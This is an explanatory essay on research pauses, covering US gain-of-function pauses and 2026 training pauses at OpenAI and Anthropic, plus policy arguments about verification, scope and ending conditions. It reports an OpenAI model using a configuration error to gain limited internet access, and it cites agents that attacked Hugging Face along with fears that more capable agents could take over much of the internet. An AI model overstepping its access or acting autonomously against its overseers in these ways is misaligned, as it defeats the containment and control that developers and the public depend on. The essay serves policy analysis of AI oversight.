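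### The two American pauses on gain-of-function research

Sometimes officials suspect that the existing rules are inadequate but don't yet know what should replace them. A pause stops some of the work while they find out.

In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more likely to spread through the air among mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, but NIH later let ten continue, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were trying to develop infected mice for testing treatments, work that critics of the pause considered too useful to stop.

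During the pause, the government commissioned a large study of the risks and benefits, which an advisory board used to write recommendations in 2016. The board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The study could compare the risks of different experiments, but it also revealed that there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate how often accidents would happen.

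NIH ended the pause in December 2017, after just over three years, when the health department adopted a new review process. The new process was better, but the phrase that determined which projects needed review was still vague, and by early 2023 the department's committee had reviewed only a handful of projects.

The May 2025 executive order suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research with any biological agent, not just three viruses. By July, NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The suspension was to last at least until the new policy was complete. For the most dangerous work, it was followed by a ban on federal funding, which Bhattacharya (2026) described in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

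We have learned less from this second pause. The government commissioned no public study comparable to the earlier one, and the main result was the policy. Scientists whose projects were only potentially dangerous had to keep waiting while officials wrote guidance and set up the review body, even if no one was collecting new evidence about their experiments.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

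In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One reasonable argument for this condition is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones overtake it. But a leading company is rarely far ahead of its competitors, so the condition allowed Anthropic to continue in most situations where a pause might matter.

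The first pauses came after the July incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. It lasted two weeks, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Anthropic also stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities that summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

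*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in early September Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. No joint pause followed. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days.

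OpenAI later wrote that this pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic had given much the same reason for abandoning its pledge.

Yet on 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large dataset. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It said that no incident had caused the delay, and that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

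Besides changing its schedule, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over a hundred more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make the next one more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing and Anthropic expects them to make up for part of the delay.

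As of December 2026, OpenAI is therefore training its most capable models again, while Anthropic's next pretraining run is still on hold. No law requires either company to pause.

| Pause | What it covered | What ended it, or should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments worldwide, voluntarily | Agreement on precautions at Asilomar |
| US gain-of-function, 2014–17 | New federal money for some work on three kinds of virus | A new review process |
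| US gain-of-function, from 2025 | Federally funded work with any agent | A permanent funding ban for dangerous work, and new guidance and a review body for potentially dangerous work |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | The company's own decision |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | The company's confidence in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | The company's satisfaction with security and alignment |

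### Arguments for and against pausing AI

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they didn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because researchers had no good use for the time. Models weren't yet capable of much deception or independent action, so studying those dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks that researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

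The argument is persuasive for research on the models' behaviour, but some preparation doesn't need an advanced model. Governments could have used six months in 2023 to hire experts, write reporting rules or improve security at the companies.

Amodei's more urgent reason is his fear that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. This is a guess about future models, and forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong in both directions. But if he is even roughly right, a government that waits for such an attack before writing rules will act too late.

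In 2023, Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggested more generally that where nobody can assess a risk reliably, slowing or pausing AI development might be necessary until better methods exist. This would give developers a reason to fund those methods, much as the strict NIH Guidelines encouraged biologists to test their assumptions. The approach works only if someone can say what would count as a good enough assessment, since otherwise the pause could last indefinitely.

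The usual objection to a pause is that other developers will carry on. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, though he does want companies to slow down.

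thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is an objection to an American pause that China doesn't join. The newsletter writer would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. That is a fair request, because the answer would show whether Amodei objects to pausing itself or only to doing it alone. He also mentions AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and both would still apply if everyone joined.

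Delay could also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medical research, a long pause will leave some patients without treatments they would otherwise have had. This argument is much stronger against stopping all AI work than against postponing a single training run by six weeks, because researchers can keep using existing models during the delay.

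A pause could also let chips and ideas accumulate, so that companies make a sudden leap when it ends. Anthropic expects smaller projects to recover some of the time it lost, which suggests that this could happen on a small scale. A government could reduce the problem by limiting how quickly companies may increase their training computation afterwards, but it would then be regulating the pace of development permanently.

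### What a pause needs

A pause needs to be narrow enough to spare useful work but broad enough to stop the danger. NIH made exceptions for ten of 21 projects, which suggests that officials made the original pause too broad, or at least drew it up too hastily. Anthropic's delay is too narrow because it covers only pretraining, and a developer can also make an existing model more capable through reinforcement learning, better tools or more computation when the model answers a question. If the danger comes from agents that act on their own, stopping only pretraining may do little to reduce it in the short term.

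The line between safety research and capability research is especially hard to draw. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts security and safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company itself decides which work qualifies. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful for building its successor. The 2014 pause had a similar problem with the work on MERS in mice.

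Outsiders also need a way to check that the work has stopped. In the biological pauses, NIH could withhold money from projects, although it had less control over privately funded research. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell when it originally planned to start pretraining or when it actually will. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already disclosed a delay to investors in its October share prospectus. That makes the claim more believable, since a company can face legal action for misleading investors, but it doesn't replace an inspection.

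Embedded evaluators could check the training schedule from inside the company, and Amodei regards them as the main way to verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with some, but thezvi believes the companies are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator wouldn't need to know every trade secret to confirm that a large run hasn't started. Records of the company's chip use might be enough, provided it couldn't hide the run in another company's data centre.

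Companies that want to pause together may also need the government's help because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can break competition law, even if its purpose is safety. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without official support. A law that required all frontier developers to pause under the same conditions would avoid this problem and remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

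The condition for ending a pause should be clear before the pause begins. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards that would limit how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each capability threshold.

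OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits. Perplexity may help track general progress, but as a condition for restarting work it has the same weakness as a compute threshold, because neither shows whether a model is dangerous.

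Amodei instead proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself without human involvement. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 40 to 70 percent in 60 to 90 days, so the wait would be long enough to matter commercially. It would still be short compared with the time most government decisions take.

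The right length for a pause depends on what people have to do during it. Within 90 days, a security team could probably repair known weaknesses, and evaluators could run many tests. The evaluators probably couldn't repeat the laboratory trial with novices, because the laboratory work alone took eight weeks and the results came out months later. The 2014 pause lasted so long partly because officials had to commission a study, debate it and write a policy before anyone could restart work.

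A fixed end date can also force a company to restart before researchers have answered the question, while an open-ended pause lets officials put off a difficult decision. A law could require the regulator, at the start of a pause, to name the evidence it needs and set a date for deciding. On that date, the regulator would have to either let the work restart or extend the pause, publishing its reasons and a new deadline.
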